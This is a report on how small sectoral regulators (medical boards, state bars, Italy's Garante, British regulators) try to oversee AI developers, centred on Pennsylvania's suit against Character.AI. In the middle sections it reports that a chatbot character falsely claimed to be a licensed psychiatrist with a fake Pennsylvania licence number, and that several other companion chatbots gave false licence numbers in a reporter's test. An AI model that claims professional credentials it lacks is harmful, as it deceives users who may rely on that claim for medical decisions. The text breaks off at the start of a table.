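# How small sectoral regulators deal with frontier AI developers

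## Who the small regulators are and how AI companies come before them

Specialised public bodies do much of the everyday oversight of work that can hurt people. A medical board licenses and disciplines doctors, and an insurance commissioner does much the same for insurers. These bodies are called sectoral regulators because their powers cover one profession, industry or subject. Legislatures designed most of them with local practitioners and ordinary firms in mind. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also been encountering companies whose products answer medical, legal and financial questions for millions of people at once. The largest are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these regulators are busy national authorities, but this report calls them small because all of them are short of money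 and technical knowledge compared with a frontier developer.

### What the regulators can do, and to whom

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine is a fairly typical licensing board. Under the state statute, which FindLaw reproduces, it has thirteen members: two state officials (or their stand-ins) and eleven people whom the governor appoints with the Senate's consent. Seven of the eleven must be medical doctors. Appointed members get $60 for each day they spend on board business, and the board has to meet only once every two months. The people it licenses pay for it. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Fees, fines and civil penalties*, income from those three sources must cover the board's spending, and the board must raise its fees if that income falls short over two years. Its budget therefore depends on the number of doctors and other practitioners in Pennsylvania, not on the size of the companies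 it might have to face.

The board has strong powers over licensees, the people and firms that need its permission to operate. It can reprimand them, order retraining, or restrict or revoke their licences, according to FindLaw's *Types of corrective action*. It has much less power over everyone else. It can ask a court to forbid unlicensed practice, and the text on Counsel Stack allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on licensed and unlicensed persons alike. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, though a chatbot that repeats one mistake in thousands of conversations might conceivably commit thousands of violations.

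The State Bar of California has similar power over lawyers. The state's supreme court, governor and legislature now appoint its board. In 2009, lawyers still elected most of the board, and the bar's main income was fees from lawyers and applicants (State Bar of California, 2009). The legislature sets the annual fee (State Bar of California, 2016), which gives politicians power over a body that formally belongs to the judicial branch. The bar's disciplinary court can reprove a lawyer on its own authority, but it has to recommend suspension or disbarment to the supreme court (California Courts, *State Bar of California*).

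Voters elect California's insurance commissioner, while governors appoint the commissioners in most other states. Fees and assessments on the industry fund the commissioner's department. The commissioner can fine an insurer, reject its proposed rates for car or home insurance, and suspend the certificate it needs to sell policies.

Data protection authorities enforce laws that cover any organisation handling personal data, whether or not it holds a licence, so an AI developer is a much more natural target for them than for regulators that depend on licensing. Italy's authority is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). Each chamber of parliament elects two of its four members for a single seven-year term, according to Parlamento italiano's *Misure urgenti per assicurare la continuità delle funzioni del Collegio del Garante* (2019). The state budget funds it. The Garante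 can order a company to change how it uses data, ban the use, or impose a fine.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali uses these powers often. Its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists 506 corrective or punitive decisions in the year, 130 inspections and more than €37 million in fines collected. At the start of 2025, it restricted the use of Italians' data by the two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. But it also dealt with energy telemarketers, an airport's face-recognition gates and an Amazon warehouse that kept notes on its workers' health and union activity. The public sent in 145,846 reports and 4,288 complaints on these and other subjects.

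A few governments have created offices specifically for AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is part of the state's Department of Commerce, which funds it and whose head appoints its director. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) gives the office no power to fine anyone, but a company can apply to it for a regulatory mitigation agreement, under which the state temporarily relaxes a rule that impedes the company's product. In return, the company accepts limits on users, safeguards, reporting duties and regular audits. The first term lasts up to twelve months, with at most two extensions of twelve months each, and the office may end the agreement at any time for any reason. A company that breaks the terms loses this relief and faces whatever penalties other laws provide. Only companies that seek relief are subject to the office's audits. National Law Review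 names three that did: ElizaChat, with a mental health app for schools to offer teenagers, Dentacor, which assists in diagnosing dental conditions, and Doctronic, which handles prescription refills.

Standards bodies don't impose penalties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Federal officials choose its leadership and Congress funds it. It works with developers by agreement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the think tank CSIS, lists testing arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has the least formal power of the bodies in this section, yet it gets to examine frontier models before their release. A medical board has no comparable access, even though it can end a doctor's career.

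### From the developer to the patient

A model often reaches the public through a second company. The frontier developer trains the model and sells access to a deployer, such as a hospital, a law firm or a start-up with an app, which uses it to serve its own patients, clients or customers. Sectoral regulators mostly deal with the deployer, which knows its customers but often can't explain why the model behaved as it did, because it is the developer that knows what went into the model. Some companies are both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, sells its models to other firms and also runs ChatGPT for the public.

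A doctor in Manchester might ask an assistant that runs on a frontier model whether a patient can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and pass on the answer. If the advice is bad, the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, can hold the doctor to account, whatever software the doctor used.

If she instead asks a health app that runs on the same model, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, may have jurisdiction. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports the MHRA's position that AI with a "medical purpose" very likely counts as a medical device and must meet the device rules before it goes on the market.

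Or she might ask the chatbot. No doctor is involved on this route, and whether the chatbot is a medical device depends on what the developer intends it for. The Information Commissioner's Office can take an interest in the health details she typed, as it can on the other two routes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has published guidance on how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots, including which aspects of them the Act does not cover.

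The same words could appear on the screen on all three routes, but who may complain about them differs. Health regulators have the weakest claim to jurisdiction on the only route where the developer deals directly with the patient.

American states face the same problem, with more regulators involved. Under a Utah rule described in *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025), a deployer whose AI provides the services of a regulated occupation, such as healthcare, must tell customers at the start of the exchange that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot can also raise licensing issues through what it tells users about itself. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the medical board asks a court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence, after one of the company's characters gave an investigator a false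 medical licence number.

Unlike OpenAI, Character.AI and Doctronic are not frontier developers. Character.AI runs its own language model on a platform where more than twenty million people a month talk to invented characters, but it does not train the most capable general-purpose models. Doctronic is a health technology company whose agreement with Utah has since led to a dispute. Beating Character.AI in court or negotiating terms with Doctronic does not show that a regulator could do the same with OpenAI, which has far more money to spend on lawyers and sells a general-purpose product.

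Legislatures have also begun to write laws specifically for frontier developers. Whereas a medical practice act regulates a service to a person and the competence of whoever provides it, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start from the model. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and both keep their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Fines run to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and creates a new state office at the developers' expense. CSIS found that the EU AI Act covers more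 models and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The two American laws address catastrophes, which RAISE defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Bad advice to one patient about ibuprofen falls far below that threshold, however powerful the model, so it remains a matter for sectoral regulators, if anyone regulates it at all.

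### Reach, capacity and nerve

A regulator that takes no action against an AI company may be short of reach, capacity or nerve, and it is hard to tell which from outside. A regulator has reach if its legal powers cover the company and its conduct. Capacity is the money, skilled staff, information and time it has for using those powers. Nerve is its willingness to use them when doing so risks defeat, cost or retaliation. Three invented cases illustrate the differences.

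A state pharmacy board can have ample resources and still lack authority over an AI developer. It could discover that a chatbot has been recommending dangerous doses, and have a healthy budget, a software engineer on staff and members eager to go to court. But if its statute covers only those who dispense medicines, it can't act against the chatbot's developer, who doesn't dispense any. More money would not change this. The board would need a new statute or a judge willing to read "dispense" broadly.

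A regulator can have legal authority and the will to use it but still lack the capacity to bring a case. For example, an insurance commissioner might win office promising to use a statute that plainly covers suppliers of claims software. The commissioner demands records from a developer, which complies by delivering eleven million test logs. The department's only data analyst is still working out the file format when the deadline for bringing a case passes.

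In another case, a data protection authority has undisputed jurisdiction, a finished investigation and lawyers who expect to win. A week before the vote, the developer makes it known that it is choosing between two countries for a new data centre. The members lose their nerve and decide to publish advice instead.

In real cases these shortages rarely occur separately, partly because they worsen one another. When a regulator's legal reach is doubtful, a case is slower and more likely to fail, so it takes more staff and more courage to bring than a case on settled law. But a regulator can have the staff and the courage and still lack the reach. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is not small, and its data and technology unit has 80 people. It has opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships since December 2023, and Bird & Bird report that it concluded it lacked jurisdiction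 in four of them. Those four included Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, where it took 15 months to reach that conclusion, and Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic.

The Garante learned the same lesson from its case against OpenAI. In March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned the service from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for, among other things, failing to establish a legal basis for training its models and failing to check users' ages. The Garante was willing to act and had the capacity to build a case, but on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the 2024 decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

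The dispute was over whether OpenAI's Irish subsidiary moved the case to Ireland. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a company whose processing affects people in several member states answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI set up the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. The Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations already complete by that date, and sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. Under that opinion, any case still pending when the establishment appears moves to the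 new lead authority, whatever the type of violation.

So a company can lawfully move out of a regulator's reach while its case is still running. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition there "a strategic lever for risk management" for AI providers. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland, which left the Garante on its own. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind that Europe had produced. The allegations are still undecided, and if anyone takes them up, it will presumably be the Irish authority.

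## Whether a licensing law reaches an AI developer

The Garante lost its case in Rome over which country's authority should handle it. American licensing boards must first show that their law applies to an AI developer at all. Their statutes forbid people to practise a profession without a licence, and legislators wrote most of them long before software could hold a conversation. Pennsylvania is testing whether such a statute applies in its suit against Character.AI, the company behind a chatbot. The suit appears to be the first by a state medical board over a chatbot under a medical practice act, according to *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's centre for health law.

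### The complaint against Character.AI

A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and created a character to represent himself. He searched for "psychiatry" and, from a long list of results, chose "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

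The chatbot, Emilie, also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. The Pennsylvania Department of State counted about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie as of 17 April 2026.

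The medical board sued on 1 May in the Commonwealth Court, a statewide court. The National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) reports that the board wants an order that the company "cease and desist" from unlawful practice. Governor Shapiro's office said in its announcement of the suit that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company during the case.

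Under the Medical Practice Act, a court can forbid unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. The Petrie-Flom Center essay points out that the board also doesn't allege that the chatbot's medical statements were wrong. The state therefore needed only one investigator's time and a free account to gather the basic evidence, which is very little for a case against a technology company.

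### From the chatbot's words to the company's liability

The board's case depends on three propositions: that claiming to be a doctor without a licence is unlawful practice, that a company makes that claim when its chatbot does, and that neither the First Amendment nor the immunity federal law gives online platforms prevents the state from enforcing its rule.

The board has a strong case on the false claim itself. The law firm Cooley finds four kinds of unauthorised practice in the Act: practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise, and otherwise posing as someone with that authority. Emilie's answers closely fit the last two, and Cooley thinks the threshold for a violation is low. The Act's prohibition applies to any "person", which generally includes corporations under Pennsylvania law.

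Character.AI's best reply is that Emilie is fiction. An actor who plays a surgeon on television also claims to be a doctor, and no medical board takes action against him. According to Cooley's summary, the company says that users create the characters for entertainment and role-play, and that it tells them in chat notices to treat everything a character says as fiction. The investigator had also made a character of his own for the conversation, so the company could argue that he was playing along.

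Emilie's specific answers weaken that defence. Unlike a television surgeon, Emilie offered to assess a user's depression and gave a Pennsylvania licence number when asked for one. Cooley also warns that disclaimers can hurt a company, because they may show that it knew the law. It is unsettled whether a standing disclaimer outweighs a contrary answer in the conversation, and a judge could reasonably rule either way.

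It is harder to show that Emilie's claim was the company's claim. Users have made more than eighteen million characters on the platform, and *No AI Law, No Problem*, a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris, describes Emilie as one of them. Athni (2026) observes in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that the board sued only the company, not the user who made Emilie. The board accuses the company of practising medicine by "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor. A landlord who allows a tenant to run an unlicensed clinic does not practise medicine by doing so, though he may well have done something wrong.

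The comparison fails because the company's own model wrote the replies, although a user may have written Emilie's description. A user is also unlikely to have supplied the licence number. The company lists the character in searches for "psychiatry" and sells a $9.99 monthly subscription that gives priority access to the platform. On these facts the board seems to have the better argument, though it can cite no earlier ruling against a chatbot company under a medical practice act.

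Frontier developers would find it harder to blame a user, because when someone asks ChatGPT a question, there is usually no third party who invented a character. A third party is involved again when a deployer builds a product on the developer's model and instructs the model to act as a doctor. The deployer then looks like the one posing as a physician, and the developer looks more like its supplier.

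#### Platform immunity

The user's part in creating Emilie also matters for immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a stranger's post. The company could invoke Section 230 for the words "Doctor of psychiatry" if a user wrote them.

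The immunity doesn't apply well to the licence number, because it doesn't cover material that the service itself helped to create, and the service's model wrote the sentence. The company could answer that its model only elaborated on a user's idea, and courts have rarely had to decide how much a service can elaborate before it loses the immunity. The board has framed its case to avoid this issue as far as it can, accusing the company of practising medicine rather than of publishing something harmful. Gadget Review's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI for Playing Doctor Without a License* describes this as a way round the usual platform protections.

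#### Free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, and two courts changed the law on it in 2026. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. A regulator would still be unwise to count on winning this point, because users have a right to receive information, whatever produces it, and a company can argue that it expresses itself through the way it trains a model.

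If the output is speech, a court must decide how closely to examine a law that restricts it. In the Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on talk therapy that tries to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state argued that it was regulating treatment, not speech, even though the treatment consisted of words. Eight of the nine justices rejected that argument. They held that professional speech gets no less protection than other speech, and that Colorado had restricted a viewpoint and not just a topic, because it let counsellors express one view and forbade the opposite one. Colorado therefore has to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, by proving that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

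A chatbot company contesting a licensing law would rely on *Chiles*. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted in April that the ruling could significantly limit how states can defend laws that regulate medical practice. But the Court's majority distinguished Colorado's ban from ordinary licensing laws, which set the qualifications for entering a profession without dictating what its members may think.

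The Third Circuit took up that distinction in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* on 31 August 2026. Two specialists from other states wanted to advise patients in New Jersey remotely without a New Jersey licence. The judges accepted much of the doctors' argument, holding that medical advice is speech and that the licensing rule restricts it because of its content. They refused to treat the restriction as a side effect of regulating conduct, since the doctors only wanted to talk to patients.

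New Jersey still won because of the long history of medical licensing. Henry VIII gave London's College of Physicians the power to license doctors in 1518, when physicians did little except observe, speculate and prescribe. Most American states had licensing laws by the 1830s, repealed them over the following decades, and had all passed new ones by 1898. Given this history, the judges saw no reason to apply strict scrutiny. The rule also survived intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

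Pennsylvania is in the Third Circuit. State judges there don't have to follow the court's decision on federal questions, but they will probably take it seriously, and most of it helps the medical board. A ban on falsely claiming a licence restricts much less speech than the rule the Third Circuit upheld. Character.AI could comply by stopping its characters from claiming licences, and it could still host fictional doctors.

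A developer could still draw arguments from both rulings. The burden on the New Jersey doctors was slight because they could get a licence by filling in forms and paying, by their own account, about $550. A chatbot can't get a medical licence, so a licensing rule that covers its advice amounts to a complete ban. The majority in *Chiles* also treated the requirement that a patient prove injury as a point in favour of malpractice law, because it leaves breathing room for protected speech. Pennsylvania's case is easy to bring because the state can sue without an injured person, but a developer could attack that power for lacking the same safeguard.

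### A chatbot that claims no licence

Suppose a woman in Pittsburgh asks ChatGPT the Manchester patient's question about ibuprofen. ChatGPT asks which blood pressure tablets she takes and whether she has kidney trouble, then recommends a different painkiller and a lower dose of the tablets, without ever calling itself a doctor.

OpenAI's own model wrote the answer and no user invented a character, so the company can't easily blame someone else or invoke Section 230. But without a false claim, the board would have to show that the conversation itself counted as practicing medicine.

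The Act's broad wording helps the regulator. Its definition of medicine includes "the preservation of the health of man", with or without drugs, which, read literally, would cover a jogging app. Older cases also support the regulator's position. In 1907 a New York court upheld the conviction of a man who gave out no drugs but purported to diagnose a disease and prescribed a diet. New Jersey's courts later found that the owner of a food shop had practised medicine by diagnosing people's ailments and giving his opinion of the cause. The Third Circuit cites both cases as evidence that licensing laws have long covered advice.

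Those courts were dealing with people who purported to diagnose in person. The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues that a chatbot lacks the usual signs of a medical encounter. There is no appointment or clinic, and subscribers pay the same flat fee whether they want help with homework or with a panic attack. The problem is worse in mental health because therapists diagnose and treat through conversation. An exchange can move from sympathy to assessment without any obvious point at which it became care.

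*MacDonald* contains the most promising distinction for a regulator. The judges wrote that people without a licence can take part in public debate about medicine but can't diagnose or advise individual patients. A medical encyclopaedia is therefore permitted without a licence. The answer to the woman in Pittsburgh, which takes account of her tablets and her kidneys, seems to be advice to an individual patient. But the parties agreed that the doctors' advice was medical practice, so the judges expressly left open how far licensing laws have traditionally covered other speech.

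A board that made this argument against OpenAI would be asking a court to outlaw something that very many people use. Most judges would look for a narrower reading. They might, for instance, apply the law only when a chatbot gives a diagnosis or recommends a treatment. Cooley thinks companies should draw a similar line for themselves, between generic tips for managing stress and questions about symptoms followed by a diagnosis. ChatGPT would often cross that line. The board's suit against Character.AI won't settle how far the law reaches, because the court can rule on Emilie's false credentials alone.

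So far, people with complaints about ordinary medical answers have mostly relied on laws other than licensing law. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, and dangerous medical advice is among their many complaints. Unlike the medical board, a private plaintiff such as the pastor has to prove that the advice caused an injury.

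#### Legal advice and medical devices

Claims that AI companies have broken the licensing rules for lawyers have had little success. An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued DoNotPay, which sold what it described as a robot lawyer, for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm couldn't show that DoNotPay had harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later obtained an order against DoNotPay. Its complaint was about deceptive advertising, although *Curb Your AI* (2026), a note by the law firm MG+M, presents the order as a ban on unauthorised practice. Neither case decided whether an AI system that drafts a tenant's reply to an eviction notice is practising law.

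The answer may also differ for lawyers and doctors. *MacDonald* rests on the history of medical licensing, and a state bar would have to establish the history of legal licensing. General information about the law has always been available from books and form kits, so a bar would need to explain why a chatbot that fills in the form is different. It would have a decent argument when the chatbot takes a user's facts and tells her whether to settle.

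The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take up the medical cases without deciding what counts as practice. Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. To judge that intention, the agency can look beyond the company's account to the product's design, its advertising and the circumstances of its distribution. Cooley concludes that the FDA's existing powers are more than sufficient for chatbots with diagnostic or treatment functions.

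So far the FDA has left enforcement to the states. Cooley attributes this to timing and resources rather than a lack of authority. That may slightly overstate the FDA's authority, because a general-purpose chatbot is hard to classify under a test of intended use. Its maker can truthfully say that it intends the product for everything from recipes to tax returns. Software for general wellness is also exempt by statute. According to the Petrie-Flom Center essay, the FDA has since signalled interest in a review process modelled on licensing for medical devices that use generative AI, but this would cover only products that already count as devices.

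### One company at a time

Even a complete victory over Character.AI would bind only that company. In the weeks after the suit, Jaxon White, a reporter for the newsroom Spotlight PA, looked for the same fault in ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots chosen by the newsroom (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose*). White picked a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

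The test doesn't measure how often this happens to ordinary users, and some of its five results would help a regulator more than others. Talkie already offered a "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 connections to users. Replika's chatbot at first said it couldn't give medical advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told the chatbot that it was a doctor. A company could plausibly say that such a user knew what he was getting, since he had asked for it.

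ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to hold medical licences in the same circumstances. This matters for applying the Pennsylvania case to frontier developers, because the board's strongest theory depends on a chatbot falsely claiming to hold a licence. According to the Petrie-Flom Center essay, such claims will probably become rarer across the industry, since companies have a strong reason to remove them now that a board has shown it will sue. White's results suggest that this had not happened at the smaller companies by June. Publicity about the suit had not made them fix an obvious fault, and the state would have to pursue each of them separately.

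Character Technologies, the defendant, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liability from lawsuits. It already had an offer from Disney to buy its assets for $20 million, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. The Commonwealth Court does not appear to have ruled on the board's claim before the filing.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, with an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. A suit to stop unlicensed practice seems to fit this exception, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a court will agree. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* reports that a bankruptcy judge in Pennsylvania criticised New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that her suit over kits for untraceable guns was exempt.

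The sale is a bigger problem for the board than the pause. Buyers in bankruptcy usually take a company's assets without most of its liabilities, so an order against Character Technologies might not bind whoever runs the chatbots next. In early December the company announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the bankruptcy court's approval, and that the service would keep running. If the old company is left without a business, the board may have to bring a new case against the new owner, and the Commonwealth Court may never decide whether a chatbot's claim legally counts as its operator's.

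The sale also gave the states another way to get what the board wanted. On 14 October, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what conditions a buyer should have to meet. The coalition had 40 members, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that one condition is the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or attorneys. The coalition cited the Pennsylvania suit. Its filing only reserved the right to object, so it didn't oblige the buyer to accept anything. If the conditions are included in the terms of sale, Emilie and characters like it will be removed, but this won't set a precedent that a board could use against anyone else.

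### Laws that name the chatbot provider

State legislatures have passed new laws without waiting for the courts to rule. Many of these laws settle the points where Pennsylvania's argument is weakest, but only for particular kinds of chatbot.

The simplest laws restrict the use of professional titles. Oregon forbids any "nonhuman entity" to use a nursing title. Tennessee bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. California's AB 489 covers terms and letters such as "MD", as well as screen designs that falsely imply a licensed clinician is present. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys the system and gives the relevant licensing board jurisdiction over violations, so the board does not have to argue that a company "practised" a licensed profession. These laws should also be the easiest to defend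 under the First Amendment, because they target false or misleading claims.

Other laws restrict the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Delaware, which isn't on that list, has barred nonhuman entities from practising medicine or getting a licence to do so. That prohibition clearly covers software, but a court would still have to decide when a conversation counts as practising medicine.

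Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which maintain a humanlike relationship with the user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

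Several of the twelve forbid a provider to program or permit its chatbot to pose as a mental health professional. The word "permit" defeats much of Character.AI's defence, since a company can permit a claim even if a user set it up. Connecticut goes further for children. With narrow exceptions, a provider there may not offer a companion chatbot to a minor if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot can offer mental health services. Under such a rule, it makes little difference who wrote the character's description.

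Some of these laws probably cover frontier developers too. Most apply only to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over time, and a developer could argue that its general assistant is a tool rather than a companion. But Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". ChatGPT does that, although exceptions for business uses may exempt some versions. Colorado's restrictions on professional claims extend beyond mental health to other healthcare providers, dietitians and attorneys.

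These measures do little for the woman in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania is not one of the twelve states, and its governor's proposals for companion chatbots cover children's safety and reminders to users that they are talking to a machine. Even in Colorado, the rule on professions concerns what a chatbot claims to be. An ordinary answer about ibuprofen contains no such claim and isn't therapy, so in most states its legality would still depend on the old practice acts.

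Therapy bans are also more exposed to constitutional challenge than medical practice acts. When Colorado defended its conversion therapy ban in *Chiles* as a form of traditional licensing, the Supreme Court replied that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. In *MacDonald*, the Third Circuit could rely on centuries of medical licensing, but a state defending an AI therapy ban would have only about fifty years of counsellor licensing to cite. The state could point to a 2023 decision in which the Second Circuit upheld New York's licensing of mental health counsellors because the law depended on the purpose of the conversation, not its content. However, that decision came before *Chiles* and concerned people who could apply for a licence. Federal law may preempt some of these state laws before a court decides the question.

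## Capacity to supervise an AI developer

Pennsylvania gathered its evidence against Character.AI with one investigator and a free account, because any user could see the chatbot's false claim. Most faults in frontier models are harder to find. Suppose a medical board hears that ChatGPT recommends dangerous doses more often to people who write in Spanish than in English. To check, it would have to ask the model thousands of matched questions, pay pharmacists to mark the answers, and find out what OpenAI's pre-release tests had shown. The board would need the means to do this even if its statute plainly covered OpenAI.

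### Money, staff, access and time

Without money, the board can't pay the pharmacists, or the lawyers who would have to defend its findings on appeal. It will tend to pick cases that are cheap to prove, usually obvious faults at smaller companies.

A board with money but no technical staff could hire a consultant to run the tests. Someone at the board would still have to decide what to test, and notice if the Spanish questions were harder than the English ones. California's attempt to list its own software shows how much this matters. *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes how a 2023 law required the state's technology department to inventory all high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The department polled the agencies in two emails and reported that there were none. Yet the state's unemployment insurance programme uses a Thomson Reuters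 algorithm to score how likely each application is to be fraudulent.

The agencies may have read "high-risk" narrowly, which would make the definition partly to blame. Federal agencies also left systems out of their first inventories, even though they had much more guidance. But an engineer would probably have known to ask the unemployment agency how it chose which applications to investigate. California was questioning its own agencies and didn't have to deal with company lawyers, so it should expect more trouble getting answers from a developer.

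Even good engineers can only test a model from outside unless the law or the company gives them access. They can measure how often ChatGPT gets doses wrong this week, but can't tell whether OpenAI knew about the problem before release. Under a new power, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), will be able to require a technical report from an outside expert and make the company pay for it. William Malcolm, an ICO director, described the power at a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). It should give the ICO access at little cost, though staff must still know what to ask for and whether to believe the answer.

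A regulator that has every other resource it needs can still run out of time. Neither the ICO nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain, can veto new AI products, and both usually start work on a product when people are already using it. If an investigation takes eighteen months, the developer may have replaced the model twice by the end, and can then argue that the findings concern a product it no longer sells. More money would speed up testing, but it wouldn't shorten the period a company has to respond or the wait for a court date.

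More of one resource rarely makes up for a lack of another, and it can make the lack worse. For example, a regulator that gains access to a developer's test logs needs more analysts than before. AI may provide some of the most useful exceptions. The EHRC received more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on a code of practice, after about 500 to an earlier draft, and used AI to sort them by theme for its staff to review. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that the work would otherwise have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. But sorting consultation responses is easier than judging a developer's safety tests, where a mistake by the software could be hard to spot.

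### What British regulators told Parliament

When the committee asked the EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom what would make AI easier to regulate, Stephenson talked mainly about funding. The government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum for its statutory functions, and has kept it there since. The commission expected only a small cost-of-living increase for the coming year. Stephenson called the freeze a 35% cut. If that figure is right, the commission would need a budget of about £26 million to restore what it has lost, before paying for anything new. Its duties have meanwhile grown to include reporting on the gender pay gap.

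The EHRC can demand the data behind a system it suspects is discriminatory, and Stephenson told the committee that it lacked capacity more than powers to deal with bias in AI. The commission had recently backed an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded the case alone. Every such case draws on a fixed budget, so the commission has to turn others away. In early 2025 the government promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

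The other two witnesses were less worried about money. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom named the pace of change as the biggest challenge, but thought Ofcom had the resources to meet it, with around 100 technology experts and around 60 in AI and machine learning. Malcolm said the ICO could always use more but worked within its budget. The Computer Weekly headline *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* therefore fits the EHRC much better than Ofcom. Because all three witnesses had some reason to shade their answers, either describing a shortage to get a larger budget or sounding ready to get new duties, the frozen budget is better evidence than their opinions of it.

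Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, and their resources differ widely. The table compares the three witnesses' organisations with two American regulators from earlier sections and a large frontier developer.

| Body | Known resources and workload | How it can examine a developer |
|---|---|---|
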